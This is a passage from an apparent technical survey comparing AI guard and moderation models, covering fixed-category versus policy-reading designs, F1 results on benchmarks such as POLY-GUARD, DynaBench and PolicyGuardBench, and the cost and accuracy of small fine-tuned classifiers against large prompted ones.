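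Developers of guard models face the same choice, because a guard's safety categories are a labelling scheme. A fixed-category guard learns one set of categories in training, which builds the policy into its parameters. In effect, it computes a function f(c) of the content c alone. A policy-reading guard computes f(p, c), where p is a policy that the user supplies with the content. If two users' policies require opposite verdicts on the same message, a fixed-category guard gives both users the same verdict, so it must be wrong for one of them.

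Many recent guards combine the two designs. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy covering more than 80 kinds of risk, which users can narrow, expand or replace. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has 13 core unsafe categories and accepts an optional custom policy in plain text. Some guards also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but *LPG* (2026) reports that this makes them more than ten times slower.

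*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards, most with fixed categories, on examples that language models wrote from the rules of eight domains. The table gives F1 for some of the guards. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard | Social media messaging | Finance | GDPR | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
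| Llama Guard 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

A low score may only mean that a guard model's categories don't cover a domain's rules. Still, replacing Llama Guard 2 with version 4 would have added 12 points on social media and lost almost all detection of GDPR violations. An update can change what a guard model's output means, as it can with Perspective.

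A guard model built around fixed categories may not apply a different policy just because the policy is written into its prompt. On random Bluesky posts, a Llama Guard model had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Majumdar and colleagues tried supplying the full policy, but this did not close the gap.

Training can encourage a guard to use the policy. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples in pairs. In some pairs, the record of an AI agent's actions stays the same and the policy changes, for instance to permit an action that it had prohibited. A guard that ignored the policy would label both examples the same way and get one wrong. In other pairs, the policy stays the same and the record changes.

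Guard models that read a policy still lose accuracy on benchmarks built by other developers. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard was right on 89% of its developers' test cases, compared with 67% for DynaGuard-4B. On DynaBench, built by DynaGuard's developers, AdaGuard scored 72% and DynaGuard 74%. This is the same pattern seen in classifiers of social media posts, although these benchmarks cover chatbot conversations and agents' actions.

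The test setup can affect a guard's score even more than the choice of guard. Feng and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard-4B, a fixed-category guard, had an F1 of 0.04 on DynaBench. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) gives 0.70 for the same guard and benchmark. The two papers may have presented the policy differently or mapped the guard's outputs to "safe" and "unsafe" differently. Even 0.70 is only slightly above the score for flagging everything, which would be about 0.66 because about 49% of the cases are violations.

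Pham and colleagues trained a small guard model, UniGuard-0.6B, on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. The training data at first contained no custom policies. The researchers then added some custom policies and measured the effect on F1.

| Benchmark | UniGuard | With policies in training |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 70.3 |
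| DynaBench | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.5 |

The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, so the 5.5-point gain on that benchmark shows that the guard got better at applying policies like those it was trained on. There is little sign that it got better at applying unfamiliar ones. Only DynaBench tests that ability, because ATBench doesn't supply a policy with each case, and the gain on DynaBench was 0.4 points.

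### Small trained models and large prompted ones

Results differ on whether a small fine-tuned model or a large prompted one is better, partly because the training data match the test data more closely in some studies than in others. The table compares results from 2026. Scores are macro-F1, except that PolicyGuardBench uses F1 and the averages from Edman and colleagues include a few other measures.

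| Test | Small model's training data | Small model | Large prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (October) | same corpus | DistilBERT, 0.80 to 0.82 | GPT-6 Sol, 0.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (October) | same corpus | DistilBERT, 0.80 to 0.82 | GPT-6 Sol, 0.68 |
| Dynamic (October) | same corpus | DistilBERT, 0.80 | GPT-6 Sol, 0.90 |
| Dynamic (October) | another corpus | DistilBERT, 0.43 and 0.46 | GPT-6 Sol, 0.90 |
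| 17 harmful-text tasks (August) | all datasets | Qwen3-4B, 0.70 | GPT-5 mini, 0.55 |
| 17 harmful-text tasks (August) | test dataset left out | Qwen3-4B, 0.56 | GPT-5 mini, 0.55 |
| PolicyGuardBench (October) | no custom policies | UniGuard-0.6B, 0.65 | GPT-5.2, 0.82 |

When trained on data from the same corpus, the small model usually outperforms the large one, as it did on the obstetric notes. Dynamic is an exception, probably because its texts were written to defeat trained classifiers. Without such training data, the small model's advantage shrinks or reverses.

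HatEval is another exception. GPT-5 mini scored 0.67 on its main task, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.56 after training on HatEval alone and 0.57 after training on all the datasets. The mismatch between HatEval's official training and test sets probably explains the gap.

Some of the small models' failures may be partly due to the threshold for flagging text. DistilBERT trained on Measuring Hate Speech had a macro-F1 of 0.27 on HateCheck, where a program that flags nothing would score 0.24. The model was evidently flagging very little, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss. Paschalides and colleagues applied the trained classifiers unchanged, so their results don't show how much a lower threshold would have helped.

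Prompted models have improved, but the gap remains on some datasets. GPT-6 Sol, the newest general model in these comparisons, still scored at least 12 points below a trained DistilBERT on Measuring Hate Speech. It scored 0.98 on HateCheck, so it can recognise hate in simple sentences. Its lower score on real comments may come from applying the definition differently from the annotators or using a different threshold for hostility, and labels from the target corpus can correct both.

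Smaller models also save money when there are many posts to check. Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 HateCheck texts, while the best decision model, Jev, cost $0.03 and scored 1.6 points lower. On Measuring Hate Speech, the best out-of-the-box model was the 2-billion-parameter Decider, at 0.80, 12 points above Sol. It scored only 0.59 on Dynamic, so a developer would have needed labels from the target corpus to choose it safely.
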